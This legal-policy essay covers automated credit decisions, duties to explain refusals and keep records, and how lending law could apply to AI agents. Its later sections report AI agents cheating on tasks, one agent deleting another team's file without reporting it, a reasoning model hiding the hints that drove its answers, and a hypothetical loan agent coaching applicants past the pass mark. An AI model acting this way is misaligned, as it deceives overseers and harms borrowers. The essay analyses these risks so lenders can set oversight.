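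Some loan applications may still need a human reviewer. If a borrower writes that they have a gambling problem and the software can only process numbers, the lender needs someone who can read the message and act on it. A lender could avoid paying a reviewer by refusing everyone who writes anything unusual, but it would then turn away people with a good explanation, as Consumer 1 may have had for some of her spending.

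Some borrowers also have a legal right to human intervention. A lender subject to Article 18 needs someone to handle applicants' requests for it, even if its scoring model is excellent. The right partly serves to let people contest a lender's decision about them, which has some value even when the decision turns out to be correct. Colorado's version is weaker because a lender can argue that a review is not commercially reasonable.

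### Is a human reviewer sufficient?

In *Money3*, a contested ruling, people assessed and approved all five loans, but the company still breached its duty to verify. A lender that replaced its analysts with software and kept one of them to sign the results would be in no better position.

Colorado's August draft reaches a similar result in a different way, by stating in each worked example that the company's human review does not prevent liability under any other law. The store could give its shopper a proper review and still be liable if the data behind the original decision were illegal to use.

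Giving every application a two-minute human review is also expensive. Suppose a lender receives 50,000 applications a year, refuses 20,000 of them, and pays reviewers $60 an hour. Two minutes on every application would cost $100,000. If the lender instead reviewed refusals only on request, and 3% of refused applicants asked, 600 proper reviews of 45 minutes each would cost $27,000. The remaining $73,000 would pay for about 1,600 more, which the lender could use to check loans the software had approved, since those applicants are unlikely to request a review.

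## Reasons, records and the burden of proof

A refused applicant has to know what to dispute to use a right to review, and a lender defending its decision has to show how it reached it. The applicant needs a short explanation of which facts counted against them and what would have changed the answer. A regulator or judge needs the record of the individual application, including the documents, figures and times. Someone testing the model needs a technical account of its formula, training data and error rates.

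A lender cannot substitute one of these for another. Suppose a scoring model deducts 0.031 points for each percentage point of their credit limit that an applicant is using. A specialist can use that number, but most applicants cannot. "You are using most of your available credit" is clearer, but nobody could reconstruct the decision from it. Górski observes that consumers tend to get either a bare statement that AI was involved or a set of formulas with no link to their own situation.

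### What Dun & Bradstreet had to explain

An Austrian woman, identified in court papers as CK, wanted a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. The operator refused because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that showed very good credit standing. A Vienna court saw clear signs that the refusal was based on a different profile.

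Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain how it had scored CK, and the agency objected that this would reveal trade secrets. The agency lost in 2019, but Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing that ruling, decided that the agency had already disclosed enough. CK challenged the council's decision in the Vienna court, which appointed an expert. The expert wanted the agency to disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same rule had produced over the surrounding year, so that CK could check the agency's answer.

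The Vienna court then asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) what the GDPR requires. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a contested ruling, the CJEU recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision worked and why it produced its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Complicated calculations do not excuse a company from this duty.

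The court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result. With a simple model, a lender can calculate this directly. If an application scores $z$, the pass mark is $z^*$ and each unit of some fact adds $b$ points, the fact would have had to change by

$$\Delta x = \frac{z^* - z}{b}$$

An applicant who falls 0.62 points short under the model above would have needed to use 20 percentage points less of their limit, since $0.62 / (-0.031) = -20$. The lender could tell someone using 85% of their limit that they would have passed at 65%. With a neural network, the lender would have to search for such a change by rerunning the model with different inputs.

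The words "actually applied" may be the most demanding part of the ruling. The CJEU left it to the Vienna court to establish whether the agency had used a different profile. If so, the agency must explain the difference, because an accurate account of another calculation does not help CK contest the one it used.

An Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that EU law rules out such a blanket exclusion. A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. A lender therefore has to keep a technical account of its model, even if no borrower ever reads it.

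The right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, which after *SCHUFA* can include an outside agency's score.

Regulators have begun to impose fines over poor explanations. In 2025 Hamburg's data protection commissioner, the HmbBfDI, fined a financial company €492,000 for not adequately answering customers who asked why they had been refused credit cards. According to the HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), the company's software had refused several customers with good credit. The company cooperated and improved its process, which reduced the fine considerably. It accepted the penalty, so no court examined the case. The regulator's statement does not explain why the software refused customers with good credit, which a responsible-lending regulator would also want to know.

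### Specific reasons in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require American lenders to explain refusals. A refused consumer is entitled to the specific, principal reasons, and a lender that does not state them in its notice must tell the applicant how to request them. Saying only that the applicant did not reach a qualifying score, or did not meet the lender's internal standards, is not enough.

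The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons to be factors that the scoring system actually used. The lender has to disclose a principal factor even if the applicant will not see how it relates to repayment, but does not have to explain how or why the factor counted. "Length of residence" can therefore be a sufficient reason in the United States, whereas CK could ask for more under the Austrian ruling.

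The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has withdrawn *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), its guidance on how these rules apply to lenders that base credit decisions on complex algorithms. The law firm Krieg DeVault summarised the principle as being that a lender cannot excuse a breach by saying that its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* dates the withdrawal to 12 May 2025, when the bureau withdrew 67 documents at once. WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments* mentions that these included multiple items about refusals based on AI or complex models.

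The bureau's withdrawal of its guidance removed a clear warning, but a lender that cannot find out why its model refused someone must still give the reasons. The Act and Regulation B still bind lenders, and neither has an exception for complex models. The National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation* points out that the bureau did not question the content or conclusions of any of the documents in its withdrawal notice. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* adds that the withdrawals were not necessarily final.

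### Who must prove that the lender checked

Explanations mostly help people whom a lender has refused. When a borrower disputes a loan that the lender approved, the outcome can depend on who has to prove what happened.

In *CA Consumer Finance* (2014), the CJEU held that national law may not require borrowers to prove that a lender failed to inform them properly or to check their creditworthiness. The lender must prove that it did both. This is sensible because a borrower has no way of showing what a lender's computer did or didn't do.

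The lender cannot shift the burden back to the borrower with a standard contract term either. In the contract in this case, the borrower acknowledged receiving the required information form. Courthouse News reported that the judges treated this term as an "indication", which the lender had to support with other evidence. By the same reasoning, a lender would gain little by having borrowers tick a box on its website to confirm that it has assessed their finances.

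The court was less strict about the check itself. *Burden of proof of fulfilment of pre-contractual information duties on credit provider* (2014) quotes the operative part of the ruling, under which a lender may rely solely on information from the borrower if it is sufficient and any bare declarations come with supporting evidence. The lender does not have to check systematically whether the information is true. The Australian duty to take reasonable steps to verify is stricter. The ruling also interpreted the 2008 consumer credit directive, whose replacement requires lenders to verify information appropriately.

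An EU lender could therefore check a borrower properly and still lose in court for lack of evidence. If its software compares the borrower's stated income with their payslips but stores only "approved", the lender will have little to show a judge three years later.

### What happens to the loan

In the Czech Republic, if a lender fails to check a borrower's creditworthiness properly, the loan is void and the borrower has to repay only the principal, over a period they can manage. Two rulings on Czech law show how far EU law supports this severe penalty.

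In *OPR-Finance* (2020), a lender sued a borrower who had defaulted on a €192 credit line and sought €307 plus statutory interest. It did not claim to have checked her creditworthiness, and she did not object. Under Czech law at the time, the loan was void only if the borrower raised the point within three years. The CJEU held that national courts must examine on their own initiative whether the lender made the check, and must apply the penalty if it did not. *Ex-officio powers of national courts in enforcing Directive 2008/48/EC* (2020) explains that the court did not accept regulators' fines as an adequate substitute, because they do not help the borrower who got the loan.

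This matters because lenders bring many of these cases to collect debts, and borrowers often do not defend them. A lender that sues many borrowers has to expect questions about its checks even when the borrower does not appear.

In *Nárokuj*, a consumer borrowed 50,000 Czech koruna (about €2,000), repaid the full 85,000 he owed and never complained. He then transferred his claim to a company called Nárokuj, which sued for the 35,000 difference, arguing that the lender had not properly tested his expenses. The Czech court, the lender and the European Commission all thought it would be disproportionate to void a loan that had been fully repaid and had caused no harm.

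In *Narokuj* (2024), the CJEU held that member states may make a lender forfeit its interest for failing to check a borrower's creditworthiness, even if the borrower came to no harm. The duty to check exists partly to hold lenders accountable, whatever happens to a particular borrower. If lenders lost their interest only when a borrower was harmed, they could skip the check and hope no harm followed. The ruling does not require member states to adopt this penalty, and it left the Czech court to decide whether the lender had failed to make the check.

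In *Kerrigan*, by contrast, the English court required each Sunny borrower to prove a loss before recovering damages for a breach of the FCA's rules.

A penalty of this kind could be expensive for an automated lender. If its software omits the same check on 10,000 loans like the one in *Nárokuj*, with about €1,500 of interest and charges on each, the lender could have to give up €15 million. Most borrowers would probably never sue, but companies that buy claims have a reason to look for these borrowers, and they wouldn't have to investigate each one separately if the same fault affected every file.

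Forfeiting interest only works as a penalty if it leaves the lender worse off. In a 2014 French case about a €38,000 loan, the bank stood to lose its contractual interest of 5.60% because it had not checked the borrower properly. French courts would still have allowed it statutory interest, which rose to 5.71% if the borrower did not pay within two months of an enforceable judgment. On the full amount, that higher rate would have earned the bank about €42 a year more than the contract did. The CJEU held that a penalty with this effect is not genuinely dissuasive, according to *Dissuasive penalties for irresponsible lending*, an earlier post on the same legal blog.

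These rulings all concern the 2008 directive, but its replacement also requires effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties, so the reasoning should still largely apply.

### Proof and paperwork in Australia

Australian law requires less paperwork and puts the burden of proof on the regulator. The assessment needs no set written form. It must specify the period it covers, and Justice McElwaine accepted that the dates in Money3's contracts were enough to do this. Each contract showed the date Money3 prepared it and allowed Money3 to withdraw if it did not pay out the money within 14 days. A lender's software could meet this requirement with dates it already prints on the contract.

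A lender that does not supply a written copy when a borrower asks for it faces a separate penalty under section 132. If the lender has not already written one, it has to produce it from whatever records it kept. Money3's forms listed expenses of $0.00, which shows what can go wrong when software generates a document after the decision.

Refused applicants get less information than approved ones. The Act does not require a lender to assess unsuitability if it does not make the loan, so there may be no assessment to copy. From 10 December 2026, a 2024 amendment to the Privacy Act will require organisations to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions they make using computer programs. People will learn from these policies that a lender uses software, but not why the software refused them.

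ASIC has to prove each breach it alleges. It lost its claims that Money3's loans were unsuitable because it could not establish what the borrowers actually spent. A Czech lender can lose the interest on a loan without anyone proving that the borrower was unable to repay. The situations are not quite equivalent, since ASIC was seeking penalties and courts are rightly careful about punishing a company on thin evidence. But ASIC's burden is harder to meet when software makes the decision. ASIC could compel Money3's analysts to explain how they had used the bank statements, but it cannot question a program, so it depends on whatever logs and old versions the lender has kept. A court might draw conclusions from missing logs, but that is weaker than requiring the lender to prove that the check took place.

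Australia's free complaints body, the Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA), relies less on the borrower to build a case. *AFCA determinations* (Yoo, 2026) describes how AFCA asks for the correspondence, forms and notes behind the loan, and reviews the lender's inquiries, verification and unsuitability assessment. AFCA then considers whether the assessment was reasonable given the information available, and can redo it if necessary. It also takes account of ASIC's guidance, industry codes and practice, its own past decisions and the lender's policies.

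An AFCA complaint is probably harder for a lender with poor records to deal with than a court case. A judge rejected ASIC's late reconstruction of Consumer 1's expenses because ASIC had not pleaded it, whereas AFCA can do its own calculation from the bank statements. Yoo advises lenders to keep accessible records of how they assessed each application. AFCA's decisions affect only the complaint in question, and AFCA (2024) stresses that none is a precedent. Bright Law's *AFCA’s Approach to Responsible Lending* notes that AFCA also usually cannot consider a complaint about a refusal to lend.

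### One refused application

The following example is therefore set in the EU, where a refused applicant has more to work with. Anna applies online for €9,000 to buy a car, over 36 months at 8.5% a year. The repayment would be €284 a month. She declares living costs of €700, but her bank statements show an average of €1,060, as well as a €140 monthly payment to another lender that she left off the form. The software asks her about both, and she confirms the higher figures. It then calculates

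$$2{,}400 - (850 + 1{,}060 + 180 + 140 + 284) = -114$$

where the first figure is her monthly income after tax, the €850 is rent and the €180 is a loan she did declare. The lender's rules do not allow a shortfall, so the software refuses the application. The lender could write to her as follows:

> We have refused your application for a €9,000 loan. Our software made this decision. After paying your usual costs and the new loan, you would have been €114 short each month. We used your income (€2,400), rent (€850), other living costs (€1,060) and existing loan repayments (€180 and €140). The living costs are the average from your August to October bank statements. You confirmed this figure and the €140 loan on 12 November. Your credit score met our minimum and did not cause the refusal. Without the €140 repayment, we would have approved the loan. We could also have approved a loan of about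 €5,380 over the same period. If any figure is wrong, you can send us evidence. You can also give us your side, contest the decision and ask for a person to review it.

The notice leaves out the scoring formula, which did not affect the result. If the lender had written only that Anna did not meet its affordability criteria, she would not have known that the €140 loan mattered or that she could borrow less.

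The lender needs a good deal more in its own files:

| Log entry | What it helps to establish |
| --- | --- |
| The application and every later change to it | Who entered the €700 |
| The original payslips and statements, with their source and time of arrival | What the lender had when it decided |
| The transactions behind the €1,060 and the €140 | Whether the software misread a payment or counted it twice |
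| The questions to Anna and her answers | Whether she had a chance to explain |
| The version of the rules, model and cut-offs in use | Which system made the decision |
| The result of every test, including those she passed | Whether the shortfall was the only reason |
| Anything that staff viewed or changed | Whether a person took part |
| The notice, and the test runs behind its alternative offers | Whether the explanation was true |

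Running the recorded version of the rules on the recorded figures should give a shortfall of €114 again. If it does not, something is missing from the log. The version is easy to overlook, but without a record of it, a lender that updates its rules in January may be unable to show what they were in November.

A log like this contains three months of transactions belonging to someone who never became a customer. Data protection law does not let the lender keep them indefinitely just in case, so the lender should delete them once the deadlines for complaints and claims have passed.

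### When the explanation is wrong

Anna's notice is reliable because it describes the calculation used to make the decision. With a more complex model, a lender may have to produce the explanation separately, and that explanation can be wrong even if it is clear and plausible.

One common method, LIME, builds a simple model that imitates the complex one for applications similar to the applicant's. If the two models disagree on 5% of those applications, the lender might explain a refusal with a model that would have approved the loan.

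Language models can write convincing explanations of their decisions that are not accurate. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. A lender should not expect the same percentages, because both models are now old and the study used exam questions rather than loan applications. But a model that can follow a hint without mentioning it could also be influenced by an applicant's postcode and then write a plausible explanation based on income.

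Górski draws on the philosophy of science to argue that lenders should offer justification instead of a purely technical explanation. Philosophers distinguish how a scientist arrives at an idea from the reasons for accepting it. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, but other chemists will judge it by the experiments. Similarly, a judge may start from a hunch but must justify the decision by the facts and the law. On this view, a lender should show that a refusal was right under the rules that govern lending, and the borrower has little use for an account of the model's internal workings.

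Anna, a reviewer or a court can check a justification against her bank statements without knowing anything about neural networks. Justification also suits responsible lending, because the legal test is whether the loan was affordable, not how the model works.

But a justification can also hide how the decision was made. Suppose a model refuses everyone in a poor district, and a member of staff then looks through each file for an acceptable reason. Many of those applicants will have a small surplus or an old missed payment, so the lender can justify refusing them, even though it lends to applicants elsewhere with the same finances. These justifications would not satisfy the Austrian ruling, which requires an account of the procedure the company actually applied, or the American rule, which requires the factors it actually scored. Górski's standard is therefore valuable only in addition to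 a truthful account of the decision.

A lender can avoid much of the problem by using a complex model to read documents and find discrepancies, and a simple rule to make the final decision. The reason given in the notice is then the actual reason for the refusal, although the lender still has to check that the model read the documents correctly.

If the complex model does make the decision, the lender can test the explanation for a refusal by changing the facts it mentions to acceptable values and running the application again. The lender should change all of these facts together, since an applicant with both a low surplus and a recent default might be refused for either one alone. If the model still rejects the application, the explanation is incomplete.

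## Applying these standards to AI agents

An AI agent decides for itself which checks to run on each loan application. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), it can also use software tools and recruit other AI systems as assistants, and it acts directly, for example by making a payment. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which four UK regulators coordinate their work, uses a similar definition in its March 2026 paper, *The future of agentic AI*.

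For a lender, the biggest change is still the choice of evidence. A scoring system applies a rule $h$ to data $x$ that the lender selected in advance. With an agent, the data depend on the questions $q$ that it asks, so the result is

$$h(x(q))$$

Two applicants with identical finances can get different answers under the same rule if an AI agent decides when to stop reading their bank statements. Suppose a lender accepts average living expenses of up to $2,200 a month, and an applicant spent $1,900, $2,500 and $2,500 in the last three months. The average is $2,300, so a program that always reads all three statements refuses the loan. An agent that opens one statement at a time and stops as soon as the average is acceptable will approve it, unless it opens the $1,900 month last.

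The agent also talks to the applicant, whose answers may depend on how it words its questions. It may split the work among several agents, with one collecting statements, another sorting the transactions and a third deciding. The decision then depends on summaries that one agent wrote for another.

### Why the lending cases might apply

None of the lending rulings concerned an agent. The case for applying them anyway has four steps:

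1. A duty stays with the organisation that owes it, whoever or whatever does the work.
2. If the duty is to take reasonable steps, what is reasonable depends on the risk and the available precautions.
3. Replacing a rules engine or scoring model with an agent changes both the risk and the precautions.
4. The organisation's oversight must therefore change too.

The duty almost certainly stays with the lender. The Australian Act places it on the licensee, and the FCA took the same view of agents in November 2026. It holds the firm and its senior managers responsible whether they built the system or bought it, as Albu (2026) reported in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*. The FCA's position is guidance, but the Dutch data protection authority has rejected the opposite argument from a public body. The Dutch tax authority used automated scoring that marked thousands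 of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected of fraud, and its debt recovery did them serious long-term damage. According to Reed and colleagues, the tax authority argued that it had not discriminated because no human had decided to, and blamed a poorly understood model.

Reed and colleagues nevertheless think this arrangement works less well for agents, because fair accountability requires the same organisation to have both knowledge and control. The company that trains a model knows its weaknesses but not how a lender will use it, and the lender may never learn about those weaknesses. Reed and colleagues would keep the user primarily responsible and also regulate the suppliers. Microsoft funded the research, but regulating AI suppliers would not obviously benefit Microsoft.

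This is a good reason to give suppliers duties, but not to reduce the lender's, because the lender still decides whether to use an agent, which records the agent can open and whether it can release money. The law firm Ashurst reads the DRCF as accepting that many companies may contribute to an error, while insisting that an agent's autonomy does not reduce legal accountability.

The lender is responsible for the agent's work, but not every mistake is a breach. Under *Wyong Shire Council v Shirt*, the lender has to respond to foreseeable risks. Reed and colleagues argue that an agent's particular actions can be very hard to foresee, but they accept that a user may foresee the general kind of failure. That is probably enough to require some precaution, since Justice Mason treated any risk that was not "far-fetched or fanciful" as foreseeable.

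The court in *Money3* held that reasonableness is linked to risk and precautions, but this applies only to duties that depend on what is reasonable. The American mortgage rule, by contrast, requires verified documents however hard they are to get.

### How reliable agents are

Recent tests offer some support for the claim that agents change the risk. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) explained in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary and reaching the goal in a way that undermines it. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting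 the deletion.

| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The models differ so much that choosing between them is a precaution. The figures are public, so a lender that picked a model near the bottom of the table for a sensitive job would struggle to call the resulting misconduct unforeseeable.

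Even the best figure, an average cheating rate of 0.8% over 25 scenarios, is only limited reassurance to a lender. A model could get that average by cheating in a fifth of the runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. The lender would need to know whether its own task resembles that one scenario, and because the scenarios weren't lending tasks, it has to find out for itself.

*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tested whether models get elementary tasks right every time. The top models solved between 99.3% and 100% of its task families (groups of closely related questions) at least once in four tries, but no model solved more than 92.4% of them on all four tries. The second figure matters more to a borrower, who can't have an application decided four times and keep the best result.

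Most of these failures came from a single question in the family, often the same question for models from different companies. A lender that uses a second company's model to check the first will therefore miss some errors that both models make. An applicant may also get the same wrong answer from several lenders if their agents all misread the same unusual payslip.

Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning time did little to help. This is a reason to get bank data electronically rather than from photographs of statements.

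Small error rates also add up over a long task. If an agent gets each of 20 steps right 99% of the time, and its errors are unrelated, the chance of a file with no errors is

$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$$

Nearly one file in five would contain a mistake, though many of the mistakes would not affect the decision.

Agents also make better precautions possible. An agent can read every page of every bank statement, which Money3's analysts did not do, and ask about a discrepancy within seconds. A lender can also run the same test application through it a hundred times. So the fourth step of the argument holds only in a weaker form. A lender that switches to an agent has to reconsider its controls, but it may not need more of them. It might spend less on checking arithmetic and more on reading conversations.

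### Eight candidate standards

The lending authorities suggest eight standards for an agent, with very different amounts of support.

| Standard | Closest authority | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use the relevant information held | *Money3* on declared expenses; *Kerrigan* on repeat loans | Holdings in contested cases |
| Pass known facts to whatever decides | Commonwealth Bank and David Harris | Admitted breach |
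| Give the system the goal the duty sets | Section 131 of the Australian Act; the FCA's affordability rules | Binding on the lender's assessment; the link to software goals is an inference |
| Refer cases the system cannot judge | European Banking Authority guidelines; Justice Middleton's dissent in *Westpac* | Guidance and a dissent |
| Test before use and sample afterwards | Commonwealth Bank's overdraft calculator; Earnest | Infringement notices and a settlement |
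| Name a person who answers | UK and Australian rules on senior executives; the Abarca fine | Binding on the firms covered; a settlement |
| Keep a record that others can reconstruct | *CA Consumer Finance* | Holding that the lender must prove its check; the detailed record is an inference |
| Let the affected person contest the result | Article 18 of the EU directive | Binding through national law in the EU; Australian lending law has no general equivalent |

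Applying any of these standards to an AI agent requires a further inference. That inference is small for information the lender holds, because the reasoning in *Money3* did not depend on who did the comparison.

With an agent, however, it can be unclear what information the lender has used. If the agent opened one page of a twelve-page bank statement, the lender still holds the other eleven, and a court that followed *Money3* would probably expect it to use them to check expenses. The court would not expect the agent to search everything the lender knows about the customer. Data protection law limits companies to the data they need, and PPC Land's *UK regulators warn agentic AI is already here* quotes the regulators' concern about giving agents "broad or unfettered access to data and resources". A lender can address both problems by listing the documents the agent must read in full and blocking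 its access to the rest.

Harris told one employee about his gambling, but the information never reached the systems that decided on his credit. AI agents can lose information in the same way. One agent might summarise a forty-message chat in three lines for another and leave out the gambling. If each hand-over preserves a fact 95% of the time, and the losses are independent, about 86% of facts survive three hand-overs. The lender could give important disclosures their own field in the record and block the decision until an agent or a person has filled it in.

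An agent also needs the right goal. One that aims to complete as many applications as possible is not trying to find out whether the borrower is likely to suffer substantial hardship, which is the test in section 131. An agent can also reach a bad target by routes that nobody considered, whereas a rules engine fails in ways that somebody wrote into its rules. Putting the legal test in the agent's instructions helps, but a lender that compares two versions by counting approvals and keeps the one with more has in effect made approvals the goal.

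Referral has the weakest support, because the loans that Westpac's system referred to people were not part of that case. It is also harder for agents, because an agent may have to recognise that it has misunderstood something, whereas a rules engine refers an application when it meets a written condition. Some referral rules should therefore run outside the agent. For example, an ordinary program could send a file to a person if declared and actual spending still differ by 30% after the agent has asked about the gap.

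The lender should test an agent on the same file many times, because the results can differ between runs. An agent that mishandles a file in 10% of runs has a 66% chance of passing four tests in a row. The lender should also vary the wording and layout of the documents, because the failures in *Humanity's First Exam* often came from one question in a family.

Checking a sample of decisions afterwards may be too late if the agent can act on them itself. Reed and colleagues argue that policies for reviewing an agent's decisions cannot be enough, and that its user must also impose technical limits on it. A lender could let the agent prepare the contract but have a separate program hold back the money until every compulsory check is on record.

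The person accountable for the agent needs the power to stop it and enough information to know when to stop it. Albu reported that the FCA expects firms to show they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates and how to control them in real time. The regulator's chief data officer had already said that it would use the senior managers regime to hold bosses responsible, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). Some of the information has to come from suppliers. UK outsourcing rules, which Reed and colleagues suggest as a model, already require firms to ensure that a supplier discloses developments that could materially affect its work.

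Records are harder to keep as well. A lender can rerun a fixed calculation and expect the same shortfall, but rerunning an agent may produce a different one. Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*, points out that commercially hosted language models do not reproduce their outputs exactly, even on settings meant to remove randomness. Rounding in shared hardware and unannounced supplier updates can both change the output.

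Kadaboina proposes recording each claim the agent relies on, along with its source, how it was checked, the time and a digital fingerprint of the source document. An auditor can then compare a claimed rent of $850, for example, with the bank statement without running the agent again. That comparison does not establish that the agent's conclusion was sensible. If a language model did the checking, replaying the check might give a different result, and Kadaboina calls it an open legal question whether such a replay would satisfy a regulator.

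Finally, someone who contests an agent's decision may want to challenge its search for evidence rather than its arithmetic. They might complain that the agent never asked about their second job, and only a record of its questions can settle that complaint. The *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling requires the company to explain the procedure it actually applied. The court was dealing with a credit score, but for an agent, that explanation should probably include the questions it asked.

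### Is lending a good model?

A duty of care is unusually easy to apply to lending because the lender has a licence, keeps a file on every loan, and eventually learns whether the borrower paid. When an agent negotiates a contract for a private person, a regulator may not be able to identify a responsible party as easily. The law firm Wiggin quotes the DRCF's concern that cascading errors among several agents "may make it harder to establish responsibility". The lending standards are therefore most useful as a model for organisations that already owe a duty to the person affected, such as insurers, landlords or public agencies.

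The point about measurable outcomes is less damaging because lenders measure default well but hardship badly. The judge in *Money3* could find a breach without measuring hardship, by looking at what the company did with its files.

A lender's lawyer would probably cite *Westpac* against all eight standards, because the majority in that case refused to add detailed process requirements to a statute that did not contain them. The case is a good answer to the claim that the standards are existing rules of Australian law, but a weaker answer to a claim that the lender's inquiries and checks were unreasonable, because ASIC did not challenge Westpac's inquiries and checks. A court could treat a lender's failure to test its agent as evidence of whether its inquiries and checks were reasonable, without requiring every lender to run a particular test.

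Parliament could also turn the standards into rules, but Reed and colleagues give a reason for caution. They criticise the EU's AI Act because a regulator can confirm that a company did the required testing and paperwork without judging whether either made the system safer. A list of required steps is also only as good as the regulator's predictions about what will go wrong.

Strict liability, a more radical alternative, would make the lender pay for harm however careful it had been. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 loans are unaffordable despite reasonable checks, and each does $3,000 of harm. The borrowers bear that $300,000 loss under a duty of care, but the lender would bear it under strict liability. The lender would then have a reason to buy any check that costs less than the harm it prevents, and no court would have to decide which checks were reasonable.

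Strict liability would also remove an incentive for lenders to avoid monitoring their AI systems. Reed and colleagues observe that a company that monitors its system closely creates evidence of what it knew, while one that monitors very little can plausibly claim ignorance. Under strict liability, claiming ignorance would not help a lender, because it would have to pay either way.

The difficulty is deciding which results count. A borrower may fall into hardship because of a divorce a year after the loan. If the lender must pay for that too, its cheapest precaution is to refuse anyone with little money to spare. Regimes based on outcomes also tend to become less strict in practice. According to Reed and colleagues, regulators issue guidance and go easier on firms that follow it, so the real standard falls somewhere between reasonable care and an absolute duty.

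A narrower version looks more promising, in which the lender is strictly liable only if its agent got a fact in the file wrong and would otherwise have refused the loan. A good record could prove such an error without anyone having to measure hardship. Commonwealth Bank gave customers a similar remedy when it wrote off debts after its calculator error, though no court ordered it to. The duty to take reasonable steps would still apply to all other errors.

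Reed and colleagues suggest that, for now, an agent should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. Judges and expert witnesses can apply this standard, but much depends on which human the agent is compared with. Money3's four analysts all failed to make the same basic check, and an agent that matched them would put its lender in breach. The "careful and competent" driver in the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which Reed and colleagues cite, is a better comparison. Even so, an agent with the same error rate as ten careful analysts could make all of its errors on people with casual jobs.

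UK regulators have been more cautious than the paper about changing the rules. The law firm Freshfields (2026) reported that the Mills Review expects AI that acts for people to put increasing pressure on existing regimes, but recommends a "disciplined and progressive" adaptation. A&O Shearman noted that the Consumer Duty, the FCA's general rule on treating retail customers well, would not change. That seems reasonable for lenders, whose duties already cover most of what an agent might do wrong. The paper's criticism applies more strongly to suppliers, who mostly fall outside those duties.

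### A loan agent that coaches the applicant

Ben is applying for a car loan through a lender's AI agent. He declares living expenses of $2,300 a month, which would leave him $150 short. The agent tells him that many people count only their regular spending and asks if he wants to check the figure again. He changes it to $2,100, and the agent approves the loan with $50 to spare.

A good loan officer might also have asked about the $2,300. Ben could have included a one-off dental bill, and the *Westpac* majority accepted that borrowers can cut back their spending. But the agent asked only because he was failing, and its question suggested the answer. Suppose 100 applicants fail because they accidentally overstated their expenses, and another 100 pass because they understated theirs. An agent that queries only failures can help the people who overstated, but will never find those who understated.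 A fair agent would question figures that look too high or too low.

Section 131 limits the lender to information it had reason to believe was true. A figure that its own agent prompted is poor evidence unless the bank statements support it. If they show spending of $2,300, the lender has the same problem as Money3, and it also helped create the discrepancy. No court has ruled on such a case, but a ruling against the lender would need only a small extension of *Money3*.

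Coaching fits Gray Swan's description of cheating because the agent completes the application in a way that defeats its purpose. The company also tests for dark patterns, which are manipulative ways of steering a user, and reports a rate of 30.7% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

The lender can hide the pass mark from the agent that talks to applicants. It can also check whether revised applications cluster just above that mark. If 80 of them show a surplus of less than $50 and only 10 show a shortfall of less than $50, something is probably steering the answers, because the two numbers should otherwise be similar.

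### An applicant with an agent

Now suppose Ben has his own agent, which fills in the form and uploads his documents. DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) sets out how existing UK law applies to personal agents like this. Albu reported that the FCA expects firms to work out whether they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has agreed to, what the agent may do and how the customer can get help. If the agent arranges borrowing, its supplier may also need FCA authorisation, even if the supplier calls itself a technology company. In *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, O’Hanlon (2026) summarised the regulator's position that agents need clear limits to protect consumers.

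*Money3* is a fairly direct guide for the lender, because Ben's agent is in much the same position as the broker who submitted Consumer 1's application. Whatever the agent enters on the form is a declaration that the lender still has to verify, preferably with data directly from the bank.

An agent can also probe a lender in a way that few people would bother to. If it knows that the maximum acceptable expenses lie somewhere within a $1,000 range, it can submit an application in the middle, see the result and halve the range each time. Finding the limit to within $10 takes

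$$\log_2\left(\frac{1{,}000}{10}\right) \approx 6.6$$

or seven applications, which an agent could send in a few minutes. The lender should link applications from the same person and ask why the expenses keep changing.

Ben's agent could make the application more accurate. People forget what they spend, and an agent with access to his accounts could list his real expenses. But the lender should show the main figures to Ben himself. The agent's tick in the confirmation box is even weaker evidence than Consumer 1's signature on a form full of zeros, because she at least had the form in front of her.

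### An agent that decides a welfare claim

A welfare agency that uses an AI agent to decide disability claims can apply several of the lending standards. It should use the medical certificate it already holds from an earlier claim, and give the agent any information the claimant told its telephone staff. The duty also stays with the agency, and the Dutch tax authority's failed defence supports this directly because it concerned benefits rather than lending.

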